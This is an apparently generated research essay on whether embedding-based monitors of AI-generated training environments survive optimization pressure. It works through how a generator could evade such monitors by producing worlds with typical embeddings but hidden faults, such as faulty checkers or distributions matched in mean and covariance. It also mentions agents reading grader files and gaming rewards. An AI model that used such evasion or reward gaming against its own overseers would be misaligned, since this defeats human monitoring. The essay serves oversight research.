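# Evasion of embedding-based monitors under optimization pressure from generators or agents

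## Generated training worlds and the monitors that map them

An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as steering a robot arm, clicking through a website or calling software tools, until it finishes a task. Agents acquire much of this ability through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times in an environment and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. People once built these environments by hand, but other models now generate many of them, too many for any team to read through. An embedding-based monitor is one way to check them. A pretrained network called an encoder turns each generated environment, or world, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the monitor works only with these embeddings. To test whether the worlds are typical and varied, it measures how far apart the embeddings are, sorts them into groups, or compares this week's collection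 with last week's.

An embedding keeps only part of what a world contains, and the generator, the model or program that produces the worlds, may itself be in training. Training moves a generator toward whatever scores well, so it could end up producing worlds whose embeddings are close to those of ordinary worlds but which contain a fault or teach an agent something its developers didn't intend. A difference between worlds is consequential if it changes what an agent learns or whether the world is sound, even if no one could see it on a screen.

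### How models build worlds

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) divides methods for generating environments into neural synthesis, where a network acts as the environment, and symbolic synthesis, where a model writes rules or code that a computer runs.

In *Genie 4*, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced a neural system on October 27 that simulates interactive worlds in real time, with sound. A user describes a landscape, moves through it, and can change the weather or add characters. Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Genie 4*, notes that sessions last a few minutes and that objects and visual details can shift during them. It lists agent training under future applications, next to early robotics experiments. Other neural worlds are already used to train agents. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner,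 Yan and Lillicrap trained Dreamer 4 inside a learned simulation of Minecraft, and it became the first agent to obtain diamonds in the game using only recorded data.

An overseer of a neural world usually has little besides images to work with. In a conventional simulator, the overseer can look up an object's position or mass. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From Generation to Simulation*, audited 163 papers that implement world models and found only six systems that let outside software query the state of named objects, or physical quantities such as mass, while the world runs. An encoder is therefore attractive because it needs only images.

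Agent World Model generates symbolic environments. In *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) start with the names of 100 popular websites and have a language model, GPT-5, expand them into 1,000 scenario descriptions, such as an online shop or a travel service. For each scenario, the model writes ten tasks a user might bring. It then designs a database to support the tasks, fills it with invented records, and writes the tools an agent uses to read and change them. Finally, it writes code that compares the database before and after an attempt. A language model acting as judge uses that comparison and the agent's actions to decide the reward. When a piece of code crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to repair the code, up to five times.

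The average environment has about 2,000 lines of code and 35 tools, and a hundred of them cost roughly $57 to make. Two language models inspected a sample of 100 environments and found bugs in 74% and 83% of them, though many of those bugs affect only a few tools or unusual inputs. The same models found that bugs made 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks impossible to complete. Agents still learned from the environments, and one with 8 billion parameters rose from 53.83 to 65.94 on BFCLv3, a test of tool use that played no part in building them.

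Training on 10 environments made a smaller agent much worse, training on 100 improved it substantially, and training on 526 improved it further. A developer who sees these results will want thousands of environments and will want to know that they differ from one another. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), an account of the Chinese laboratory's training infrastructure, calls building them by hand impractical and describes agents that build the environments in which later agents train.

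### What earns a generator its reward

GPT-5 stayed fixed while it wrote the worlds of Agent World Model. Other systems train the generator as well, and reward it for being useful to the learner. In GenEnv, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, introduced, one language model writes tasks and another attempts them. After each batch the first model receives

R = exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

where p is the share of the batch that the agent solved and β is a positive constant that sets how steeply the reward falls away. Take β = 10 for illustration. A batch that the agent solves half the time earns 1, a batch it solves 70% of the time earns 0.67, and a batch it solves 90% of the time earns 0.20. So does one that it solves 10% of the time.

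The formula favors a success rate of one half because tasks at that rate give the strongest training signal. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task with probability p and scores 1 for success and 0 for failure. Reinforcement learning adjusts the agent according to how far each score departs from the average, and the variance of those departures is p(1 − p). This variance is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.09 at p = 0.9, and zero when the agent always succeeds or always fails. Guo and colleagues prove that the expected squared size of the training signal is proportional to p(1 − p), up to constant factors, assuming that the policy's gradients do not differ too much in size between successes and failures. Since p(1 − p) equals 0.25 − (p − 0.5)², the signal weakens as p moves away from one half.

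The generator learns only from batches with a success rate within 0.1 of the target, and batches with better rewards get more weight. A separate KL penalty grows as the probabilities the generator assigns to text move away from their starting values. The method improved a 7-billion-parameter agent by up to 40.3% across five benchmarks, and used 3.3 times less generated data than a fixed set written by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro.

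No term in the reward depends on what the world contains. GenEnv's generator also supplies what is used to grade each task, such as a reference answer or checking code. If that code accepted answers at random half the time, the success rate would stay around 0.5, and the task would earn the full reward while teaching the agent nothing. Attempts at the task would also pass GenEnv's test for inclusion in the agent's training data, which requires only that the attempt be well formed and that the checker run without error. The KL penalty discourages large departures from the starting model but does not distinguish sound tasks from unsound ones. This follows from the formula and is not evidence that GenEnv's generator ever wrote such tasks, but it explains why a developer might want a second instrument that responds to content.

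### From worlds to distances

Two encoders, CLIP and DINOv2, recur throughout this work. OpenAI released CLIP in 2021 after training it on 400 million captioned images from the internet. It has one network for images and another for text. Training adjusts both networks on large batches of pairs so that each image's vector lies near the vector of its own caption and far from those of the other captions. The image vectors therefore encode, roughly, whatever helps to tell one caption from another. Meta released DINOv2 in 2023 after training it on 142 million images without captions. A "student" network receives one crop of an image and learns to match the output of a "teacher", a slowly updated copy of itself, on a different crop. The student also learns to predict the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. The embedding tends to keep features that stay the same across crops.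 Text encoders produce the embeddings for worlds that consist of descriptions or code.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25, or 0.96. With a measure like this, a monitor can flag a world that is far from all the others. It can also group nearby embeddings with a clustering algorithm and report when most new worlds fall into a few groups. Similarity scores depend on the encoder, so a threshold chosen for one encoder is of little use with another.

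To compare whole collections, researchers often use the Fréchet distance:

FD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings of the two collections. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are their covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With embeddings from Inception, an older image classifier, the result is called FID, and a version for video is called FVD. Li and colleagues report that several neural world projects use these scores to judge realism.

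In one dimension the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation, so it misses any other difference between two pools of worlds. Suppose the embeddings of one pool follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while half the embeddings of another are at −1 and half are at +1. The two pools have the same mean and standard deviation, so the distance between them is zero, even though the second contains only two kinds of world.

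### Alarm, filter, reward

The same distance can be used for very different purposes, and these expose it to different amounts of optimization pressure. Optimization pressure is the degree to which training, search or selection pushes content toward a high score.

A monitor creates the least optimization pressure when it serves as a passive alarm, meaning that a person reads its output and none of it is fed back to the generator. Some pressure remains, because a team that keeps adjusting its generator until the alarm stops is selecting for generators that don't trigger it. Agents add more pressure in interactive worlds, where their actions determine which parts of the world appear.

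A monitor used as a filter affects which worlds end up in the training set. Near the start of its pipeline, Agent World Model compares each new scenario description with those already in the pool and drops it if the cosine similarity to any of them exceeds 0.85, an angle of about 32 degrees. It also limits repetition by capping common categories such as online shopping. A similarity filter favours scenarios that the encoder happens to place far apart, and the more candidates it rejects, the stronger this preference becomes. If a developer then trains the generator on the scenarios that pass, the preference grows with each round, though Agent World Model does not do this. Its filter also runs before any code exists, so it can catch a second airline booking site but does not affect the code the model later writes for the first.

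Wang, Xu and colleagues measured diversity again on the finished environments. They embedded each scenario description together with its database design and tool definitions, and found that average diversity held steady as the pool grew. They also compared the code directly. Software that matches functions by code structure found no duplicates between any two environments. The names of the tools' access points barely overlapped, with an average Jaccard similarity (shared items divided by all items) of 0.004, and the overlap in raw code tokens averaged 0.183 and never exceeded 0.324. The absence of duplicate functions is a little surprising in a thousand programs that share a web framework and mostly create and update records, and it may partly reflect how the software makes comparisons. Still, the embeddings and the code comparison gave consistent results, which is better evidence than most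 projects offer. This consistency was not tested under optimization pressure, because nobody had trained the generator against either method. Different code also doesn't guarantee that an agent learns something different, since it may practise the same look-up-and-edit routine in a library and in a hospital.

An embedding score is used most heavily when it is a term in the generator's reward, as in self-play systems that penalize a task for resembling earlier ones. Training then searches directly for worlds that raise the score, regardless of how they raise it. An embedding can also affect the reward indirectly. GenEnv grades free-form answers by their similarity to a reference answer, and Guo and colleagues list embedding similarity as one way to compute it. Those grades determine the agent's success rate, which in turn determines the generator's reward.

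### How the measurement can fail

Every encoder has a blind spot, a set of differences in content that barely change the embedding. The blind spot becomes a problem when it includes differences that matter.

An encoder is excessively invariant when a large change in content barely moves the embedding. For example, it might give nearly the same embedding to two leases when only one permits pets. Oversensitivity is the opposite error, in which a trivial change moves the embedding a long way. It causes false alarms under a passive monitor. It can do more damage under a reward for novelty, because it lets a generator earn credit for variety by making trivial changes.

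Agent World Model shows that a diversity score may have little to do with soundness. Wang, Xu and colleagues ran the pipeline with three generators and computed the average distance between embeddings for each. Qwen3.5, an open model, scored 0.35, compared with 0.34 for GPT-5 and 0.31 for Claude 4.5. Yet every Qwen3.5 environment had bugs, and its tasks were rated the least feasible, at 3.15 out of 5 compared with 3.99 for GPT-5. The distances are close enough that the paper calls diversity essentially constant, and the measure was not designed to find bugs. But a monitor based only on that number would have provided no grounds for preferring one batch over another.

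Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people use it as a target. For example, a bus company that pays its drivers for punctuality may find them driving past stops full of passengers, so punctuality is no longer a fair sign of good service. Similarly, an embedding distance that tracked real variety in a generator's early output might stop doing so after the generator has trained on it, even if no one intends this. A generator may also reach a monitor's blind spot by incidental drift, which no one sought and no objective rewarded directly. For instance, the worlds that keep an agent at a 50% success rate may happen to lie there. An auditor can also apply the pressure deliberately by training a generator to find the monitor's errors.

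### What developers have published

Published work on generated worlds already makes modest use of embeddings. According to Li and colleagues, EnvScaler, a pipeline similar to Agent World Model, uses embedding similarity to measure how widely its topics spread, and V-GameGym clusters code repositories to choose varied starting points for games. Genie Envisioner, a robotics world model, generates several videos from one instruction and scores their diversity by comparing CLIP embeddings. These methods mostly measure a finished product or help select its inputs. Li and colleagues judge that methods for checking correctness are well established, while the study of diversity and realism remains preliminary. Wang, Deng and colleagues are more critical of work on neural worlds, finding quantitative evaluation of diversity "severely lacking" and almost all claims of diversity qualitative. They also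 cite the World-in-World benchmark, where visual quality did not guarantee that agents would succeed at their tasks.

Developers have written more about catching faults in single environments. *Gym-Anything* (2026) pairs each agent that builds an environment with an auditing agent, which is told to treat the builder as an adversary and to distrust its comments and unverified screenshots. DeepSeek runs its agent-built environments through an internal quality-checking platform. The training recipe in *IQuest-Q1* (2026) strips leaked solutions from the environments, blocks forbidden operations while agents run, and then searches the agents' recorded attempts for cheating.

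*Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the most detailed routine, which works from logs. Every one to three days, its developers audited between 10,000 and 100,000 training sessions across 147 environments. They searched for agents reading the grader's files and for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually meant that a constant answer was earning it. They also rebuilt what the agent had made in each environment's three best sessions and checked what it actually did.

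Almost all of this work tests whether a single environment works or whether a single agent cheated. *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (2026) criticizes the research literature for the same narrow focus and considers the quality of the whole pool of environments for training. For Genie 4, Google DeepMind describes internal evaluations for harmful or malicious content and a watermark on everything the model generates, but neither addresses what an agent would learn in the generated worlds. Public accounts of an embedding-based monitor running alongside a generator during training are hard to find, as are reports of how reliable such a monitor remains as training continues.

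### The question and three answers

A generator tuned to help agents learn, or the agents themselves, might drift toward worlds whose embeddings look typical but which differ in ways that matter. One view is that this will eventually happen, because any fixed encoder has blind spots and enough optimization will reach them. Another is that embedding monitors are still worth having as long as developers use several encoders and keep some of them out of training and selecting the generator. A third is that developers should put their effort into measuring what agents do and learn in the worlds, because that is where the differences that matter have their effect.

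## The case that optimization defeats any fixed embedding monitor

The view that enough optimization will defeat any fixed monitor starts from the fact that an embedding can hold far less information than the image it represents. A common version of CLIP turns a 224 by 224 pixel image, with three color values per pixel, into 512 numbers. The image holds about 1.2 million bits and the embedding at most 16,384, so many images must share an embedding. But nearly all possible images are static that no generator of worlds would produce, so this doesn't prove that two plausible worlds ever share an embedding.

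A better reason to expect different environments to share an embedding is that the encoder's input leaves out parts of them. In Agent World Model, two environments could have the same scenario description but different checking code, with one accepting only completed orders and the other accepting anything. An encoder that reads only the descriptions gives both the same embedding, however well it is trained.

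### Choosing among worlds with the same embedding

Let f be the encoder, w a world, P the distribution of worlds that the monitor treats as normal, and Q the distribution that the generator now produces. The monitor draws worlds from Q, computes the embedding f(w) for each, and tests the embeddings. If the embeddings have the same distribution under P and Q, the test raises alarms equally often in both cases, because its result depends only on the embeddings. A test with a 5% false alarm rate on normal worlds will flag the new ones 5% of the time, and a larger sample or a better statistic won't help. The argument also covers monitors that embed many frames from each world, since f can stand for the whole list of embeddings.

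How much can change while the embeddings stay put? Let c(w) be the consequence of a world, a number that is higher the more the world teaches an agent something its developers didn't want. The evader may be an attacker or simply a training process whose reward happens to rise with c. Its problem is to

maximize E_Q[c(w)] subject to D(f(Q), f(P)) ≤ ε

where E_Q is the average over worlds drawn from Q, f(Q) and f(P) are the two distributions of embeddings, D is a distance between them, and ε is the largest distance the monitor tolerates.

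Set ε to zero, and let D be a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator now can't change how often each embedding occurs. It can still choose which world lies behind each embedding, and the best choice for the evader is always the most consequential one. The gain is therefore

E_z[max c(w) over worlds with f(w) = z] − E_P[c(w)]

where z is an embedding drawn from the normal distribution. Say that 60% of normal worlds have one embedding, typical of kitchens, and 40% have another, typical of offices, and that consequence averages 1 in both groups. If the most consequential world with the kitchen embedding scores 5 and the most consequential with the office embedding scores 2, the generator can raise the average from 1 to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.8. The monitor's readings stay exactly as they were. The gain would be zero if worlds with the same embedding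 always had the same consequence, and a defender of the monitor needs something close to that.

A positive tolerance can only add to this gain. Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, treat the general problem of finding the worst average within a transport distance, which is the least average movement that turns one collection into another. Applied to embeddings, and under certain measurability conditions, their duality makes the evader's best result equal to the smallest value, over prices λ ≥ 0, of

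λε + E_P[max over w′ of (c(w′) − λ·d(f(w), f(w′)))]

Here λ is the penalty per unit of movement, and d measures the movement from one embedding to another. Replacing a world with another that has the same embedding incurs no penalty, whatever the value of λ. A stricter threshold can therefore remove only the part of the gain that requires embeddings to move.

### What the Fréchet distance leaves out

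A monitor that uses the Fréchet distance has a further weakness, because the distance can be zero between different distributions, such as the bell curve and the feature that is always +1 or −1 in the earlier example. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) therefore calls the distance a pseudometric. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that no choice of normal worlds avoids the problem, since any distribution of embeddings that varies at all and has a finite covariance shares its mean and covariance with a different distribution.

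Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, show how to build one. They place two points along each independent direction in which the normal embeddings vary, one on each side of the mean, at a distance from it equal to the square root of the total variance. They weight each pair by its direction's share of that variance. In one dimension this gives the +1 and −1 of the example. An Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so at most 4,096 points are needed to match the mean and covariance of a collection, however varied it is. Worlds with exactly those embeddings may not exist, but Chen optimized visual noise until its Fréchet distance was lower than that of real photographs.

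Kernel Inception Distance, a common alternative, also compares third-order averages in its standard form, but the bell curve and the two-valued feature match on those too. They first differ in the average fourth power, which is 3 for the bell curve and 1 for the two-valued feature.

A better statistic, such as MIND, can fix this. MIND projects the embeddings onto many random lines, sorts them along each line, and compares the sorted values. If it used every possible line, the distance would be zero only when the two distributions of embeddings were identical. But worlds that share an embedding also share its projections, so the evader still gains at zero distance.

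### One visible change and one hidden change

Suppose a monitor covers only part of what a generator can change. The generator can make tasks harder by cluttering the rooms, by an amount u, and by making the checker wrongly reject correct work, by an amount v. Its reward is u + v, but the monitor measures only u.

Without a limit on the generator, u and v would grow forever. One possible limit fixes the total change at (u² + v²)/2 = 1. Another deducts (u² + v²)/2 from the reward. A third keeps that deduction but sets a difficulty target, u + v = 2, which the generator meets with as little deducted as possible. The monitor may do nothing, forbid any movement in u, or subtract 4.5u² from the reward.

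| Limit on the generator | No monitor | Monitor forbids u | Monitor penalizes u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 0, v = 1.41 | u = 0.10, v = 1.41 |
| Cost | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 0, v = 1 | u = 0.10, v = 1 |
| Target | u = 1, v = 1 | u = 0, v = 2 | u = 0.18, v = 1.82 |

When clutter and checker errors share a fixed drift budget, monitoring clutter shifts the generator's drift toward checker errors. When each kind of drift is instead penalized separately, monitoring removes most of the visible drift, u, and leaves the hidden drift, v, unchanged. With the monitor's penalty, the best u satisfies 1 − u − 9u = 0, which gives 0.1, while the best v satisfies 1 − v = 0, which gives 1 with or without the monitor. Monitoring also makes the visible drift a misleading guide to the hidden drift. Before the monitor's penalty, u equaled v, so an auditor could have estimated the checker's errors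 from the clutter. The same estimate would now be 0.1 when the true value is 1.

The target has the worst outcome of the three and is the closest to GenEnv, whose generator gets the most reward when the agent solves half of its tasks. If a monitor prevents such a generator from adding difficulty in visible ways, the generator has to add it in ways the monitor doesn't detect.

When developers set up training, they choose whether to cap KL divergence or penalize it in proportion to its size. A KL penalty with a fixed coefficient does the latter. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) notes that developers often adjust the coefficient to keep the divergence near a chosen value, which makes the penalty work more like a cap.

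The example assumes that the two changes are unrelated, which matters a good deal. Adding 0.5uv to the generator's objective makes each change more rewarding when the other is present. Without a monitor, u and v then both settle at 2, and forbidding u lowers v to 1. Subtracting 0.5uv instead makes each change less rewarding when the other is present, and forbidding u raises v from 0.67 to 1. A monitor that detects only visible changes can therefore also reduce hidden faults, if those faults tend to depend on the visible changes.

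Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) studied a case similar to the example, in which the reward depends on only some of the features that matter. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes their result that optimizing such a reward can be arbitrarily bad under certain assumptions.

### Large errors and Goodhart's law

Optimizing a flawed measure does not always lead to disaster. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the error, and calculate what happens to G when they select the candidates with the highest M. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become less likely as they get larger.

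Suppose worlds are either sound (G = 1) or faulty (G = 0), and we keep those with M above 5. A sound world passes if its error exceeds 4, and a faulty world passes if its error exceeds 5. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, a sound world is about 110 times as likely to pass as a faulty one, and raising the threshold increases this ratio. If the chance of an error above x instead falls in proportion to x^−2.5, a heavy-tailed power law, a sound world is only 1.75 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 100, it is only 1.03 times as likely, so selection favors large errors almost entirely.

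El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove versions of both results. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed, the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the top candidates shrinks toward zero, but very slowly, and the goal keeps improving. If the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow a power law, the goal first rises as selection gets stricter, then sinks back to the level it had before any selection. Over part of that range, candidates with higher scores are worse on average. Based on their heavier-tailed cases, they warn that it can be counterproductive to keep less than the top 49% of candidates when the correlation between measure and goal is 0.9, or less than the top 14% when it is 0.99. Keeping only the top 1% safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995.

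These results assume that the error is independent of the goal. That seems optimistic for a monitor of generated worlds, since an encoder may make larger errors on faulty worlds than on sound ones. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has the same average and variance whatever the goal's value, but its tail is heaviest where the goal is worst. Selecting on the measure then drives the goal toward minus infinity.

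Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study dependence between the goal and the error in more detail. When the two are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the goal still rises without limit even as its correlation with the measure vanishes, which they call benign. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors go with low values of the goal, and raising the threshold m lowers the goal toward its minimum in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where a larger b means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold divides the goal by 4 when b is 3 and by 16 when b is 5. Because a lighter power-law tail lowers the goal faster here, "heavy tails are dangerous" is only a rough guide when errors depend on the goal.

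Kwa and colleagues show that a KL penalty may not help when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. Suppose a generator initially produces a world with a reward above x with probability 1/x². If it shifts so that one world in 1,000 has a reward of 10,000, the average reward rises by about 10 and the KL divergence is about 0.01. If instead one world in 100,000 has a reward of a million, the average rises by the same amount, but the divergence is below 0.0002. Making the high rewards rarer and larger in this way brings the penalty toward zero, and the true value of the worlds need not improve. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, relaxing the penalty can raise the true value without limit, provided that value has no upper bound. The two language reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested looked mostly light-tailed.

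Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, which favors the monitor because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, a bounded reward prevents the worst case they describe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest, more speculatively, that a bounded measure can still have heavy-tailed errors if the goal has a heavy tail of bad outcomes. If an outcome ruins a month of training but its embedding is typical, the error is about as large as the damage. *Take Goodhart Seriously: Principled Limit on General-Purpose AI Optimization* (2025) applies the same results about tails to general-purpose AI and argues that developers should limit how far they optimize it.

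### Knowing when to stop

If harm comes from optimizing too much, a developer might avoid it by stopping in time. Karwowski and colleagues worked out when that is possible for reinforcement learning. They describe each policy, or way of behaving, by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid shape with flat sides, and each reward function corresponds to a direction through that shape. The angle between two directions measures how much the reward functions disagree.

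Training on a flawed reward can first raise the true reward, then lower it once training reaches the limit of what is possible. Similarly, a walker who wants to go north but follows a compass needle pointing northeast makes progress until reaching a fence that runs east and slightly south. Following the needle as closely as the fence allows then takes the walker south. Karwowski and colleagues found that the true reward rose and later fell in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments in small simulated environments.

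The remedy requires an upper limit θ on the angle between the flawed reward and the true one. Training stops when the flawed reward's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times the size of that reward. With θ at 45 degrees, the threshold is 0.71. If the fence runs 20 degrees south of east, it lies 65 degrees from the needle. Each step along it then gains only cos 65°, or 0.42, which is below the threshold, so the walker stops. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments. But because it stops training whenever any true reward within the allowed angle might fall, it also lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

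A developer has no obvious way to find θ with an embedding monitor, because the angle depends on how much the encoder misses, and the monitor's readings don't measure that. If the developer sets θ too low, the rule may protect no better than ordinary training. Spot checks by experts could provide an estimate, but the developer would then be relying on something besides embeddings.

### Curves from reward models

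The best-known measurements of this effect come from language models. Developers first train a reward model, a network that learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train a language model to score well on it. This resembles training a generator against an encoder, because in both cases a fixed network scores content while training changes that content to score better.

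Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and optimized answers against the proxies. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

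R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. Best-of-n sampling means drawing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, for illustration, the gold score peaks at d = 2, which takes about 148 samples, and returns to zero at d = 4. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000.

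Larger proxies and more data made the decline gentler. A KL penalty acted like early stopping, ending optimization sooner without improving the gold score at the same divergence. The larger of two language models didn't overoptimize more than the smaller one, which counts somewhat against the idea that capability by itself makes a monitor fail. But Gao and colleagues cautioned that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

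They also estimated the benefit of replacing the proxy during training. If developers retrain it k times on fresh answers, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gold score of βd log k. This calculation relies on simplifying assumptions, but it suggests that much of the harm comes from keeping the proxy fixed.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement learning formula for these curves also fits methods that train no separate reward model, so overoptimization doesn't require a separate network to exploit. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

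Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied what the 2022 curves lacked, a rule for how the best achievable score depends on the amount of data. It grows roughly as

√min(log C, K)

where C is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they found that the predicted dependence on data accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak score. Data helps very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log C by only 1.4. Once K exceeds log C, further optimization has no more information to draw on, and the authors recommend letting K grow only as fast as log C. A pretrained encoder likewise contains a fixed amount of information about which worlds are sound, and probably not much, since nobody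 trained it to judge that.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the most sweeping version of this argument. They consider an agent that knows its environment and finds the exact maximum of a fixed objective that scores outcomes. For the result to stay above a safety threshold V, the objective must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/s) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − s))]

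bits of information about what the designer wants. Here p is the highest average chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and s is a low value, slightly above what the agent achieves by optimizing an arbitrary objective. For V = 0.5 and s = 0.01, the bracket is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs 2.3 billion bits. The designer has to specify acceptable outcomes for a great many situations, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

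The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. A second version lets value be constant within groups of similar outcomes but keeps it independent between groups. Real preferences have far more structure than that, and pretrained encoders are useful because they capture some of it. The paper also proves that, with the right amount of optimization pressure, even an objective with little information can improve on uninformed behavior, a result it calls Goldilocks' Law.

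### Where the other views part company

Most of these results describe a limit in which optimization becomes exact or endless. Real generators train for a finite time, usually under a KL penalty, and a monitor only has to work until training ends. In Gao and colleagues' curves, optimizing the proxy helps up to the peak. No theorem here shows where that peak falls for a generator of worlds.

The argument also requires that hidden faults increase the generator's reward. In the example with u and v, each unit of v added as much reward as a unit of u. If v had added none, it would have stayed at zero under any of the three limits, no matter how much the monitor missed. Faulty checkers can plausibly help a generator reach a target success rate, but many other differences that an encoder misses would not affect the generator's reward.

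Those who favor several encoders reject the premise that the monitor is a single fixed target. If a second encoder is also used to monitor the worlds, the evader must choose among worlds that share both embeddings, and there are usually fewer of those. If the second encoder was not used to train or select the generator, there is also no direct pressure to match that encoder's embeddings. The zero-distance formula still applies to the pair, so the disagreement is about how much consequences can still differ among worlds that share both embeddings, and whether ordinary training would find those worlds.

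People who prefer to measure agents accept most of the mathematics but see no reason to rely on embeddings for the main evidence. The quantity c(w) concerns what an agent learns, so a developer can measure it, including the part that comes from v, by training an agent in a sample of the worlds and testing it elsewhere.

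## The case for keeping embedding monitors, with several encoders and outside training

People who would keep embedding monitors regard an embedding as a measurement that takes little compute and has known faults. It catches gross failures in far more worlds than anyone could inspect. They don't expect any single encoder to withstand endless optimization, so they would check with encoders trained in different ways and keep at least one out of the generator's objective. The closest published defenses of this position come from image generation, where researchers have relied on embedding scores for years. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) note that generators now beat real photographs on FID, although their images remain clearly distinguishable from real ones. They kept using embeddings but averaged scores from several encoders.

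Gross failures tend to show up whichever encoder a developer picks, though it is harder to show that subtler faults are manageable too. In *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space*, Van Assel, De Brouwer and colleagues (2026) trained most of their image generators to match real photographs in a pretrained network's embedding space. They trained one without such a network, matching compressed versions of the images directly, and it failed badly. Its Fréchet distance from real photographs was 134.56 with Inception, compared with 3.46 to 6.66 for the other generators. With CLIP, which had no part in the training, it was 195.85, compared with 17.07 to 78.19.

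### What several encoders miss together

A monitor with two encoders misses a change to a world only if the change barely moves both embeddings. If one encoder misses mirrored rooms and altered labels, and the other misses mirrored rooms and altered lighting, together they miss only mirrored rooms. Adding an encoder can shrink the set of missed changes but never enlarge it. But all image encoders miss whatever the frames don't show, so a developer with two of them would probably gain more from an encoder that reads the code than from a third image encoder.

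To get the full benefit of several encoders, the monitor has to analyze each world's embeddings together. Suppose half of all normal worlds are bright kitchens and half are dark warehouses. One encoder encodes only the type of room, and the other only the light. A generator that swapped the lighting, making the kitchens dark and the warehouses bright, would leave each encoder's distribution unchanged, so an average of the two distances would stay at zero. If the monitor joined each world's two embeddings into one longer vector, even the Fréchet distance would detect the swap, because the covariance between room and light would change sign.

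How much a second encoder helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes. If each encoder misses a share p of defects and their misses have correlation ρ, the share that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two encoders each miss 10% of defects, together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 10% if the errors coincide. At a correlation of 0.5, the second encoder catches 45% of the defects that the first one misses, compared with 90% if the errors were independent.

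These figures assume that the developer investigates whenever either encoder raises an alarm, which increases false alarms. If each encoder flags 5% of sound worlds, the pair flags up to 9.75%, or 975 worlds in a pool of 10,000. Investigating only when both encoders raise an alarm would avoid most of that work, but if their errors are independent, it would miss 19% of defects, more than either encoder misses alone.

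### How similar are encoders' errors?

Measurements of this correlation for generated worlds are hard to find, so the evidence comes from other tasks. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, audited 11 pretrained encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, on five medical tasks such as outlining polyps. They left the encoders unchanged and trained a small network on top of each to draw the outline. An outline counted as a failure if its overlap with the correct one fell in roughly the lowest third of all scores. For a pool of M encoders whose failures have an average correlation of ρ, they calculated an effective size of

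M / (1 + (M − 1)ρ)

The average effective size of pools of four different encoders ranged from 1.56 for polyps to 2.92 for the optic disc. By the formula, those sizes imply correlations of about 0.52 and 0.12. If two monitors each missed 10% of defects, they would both miss about 5.7% of defects at the higher correlation and 2.1% at the lower. The formula also implies that at a correlation of 0.5 the effective size stays below 2, however many encoders a developer adds.

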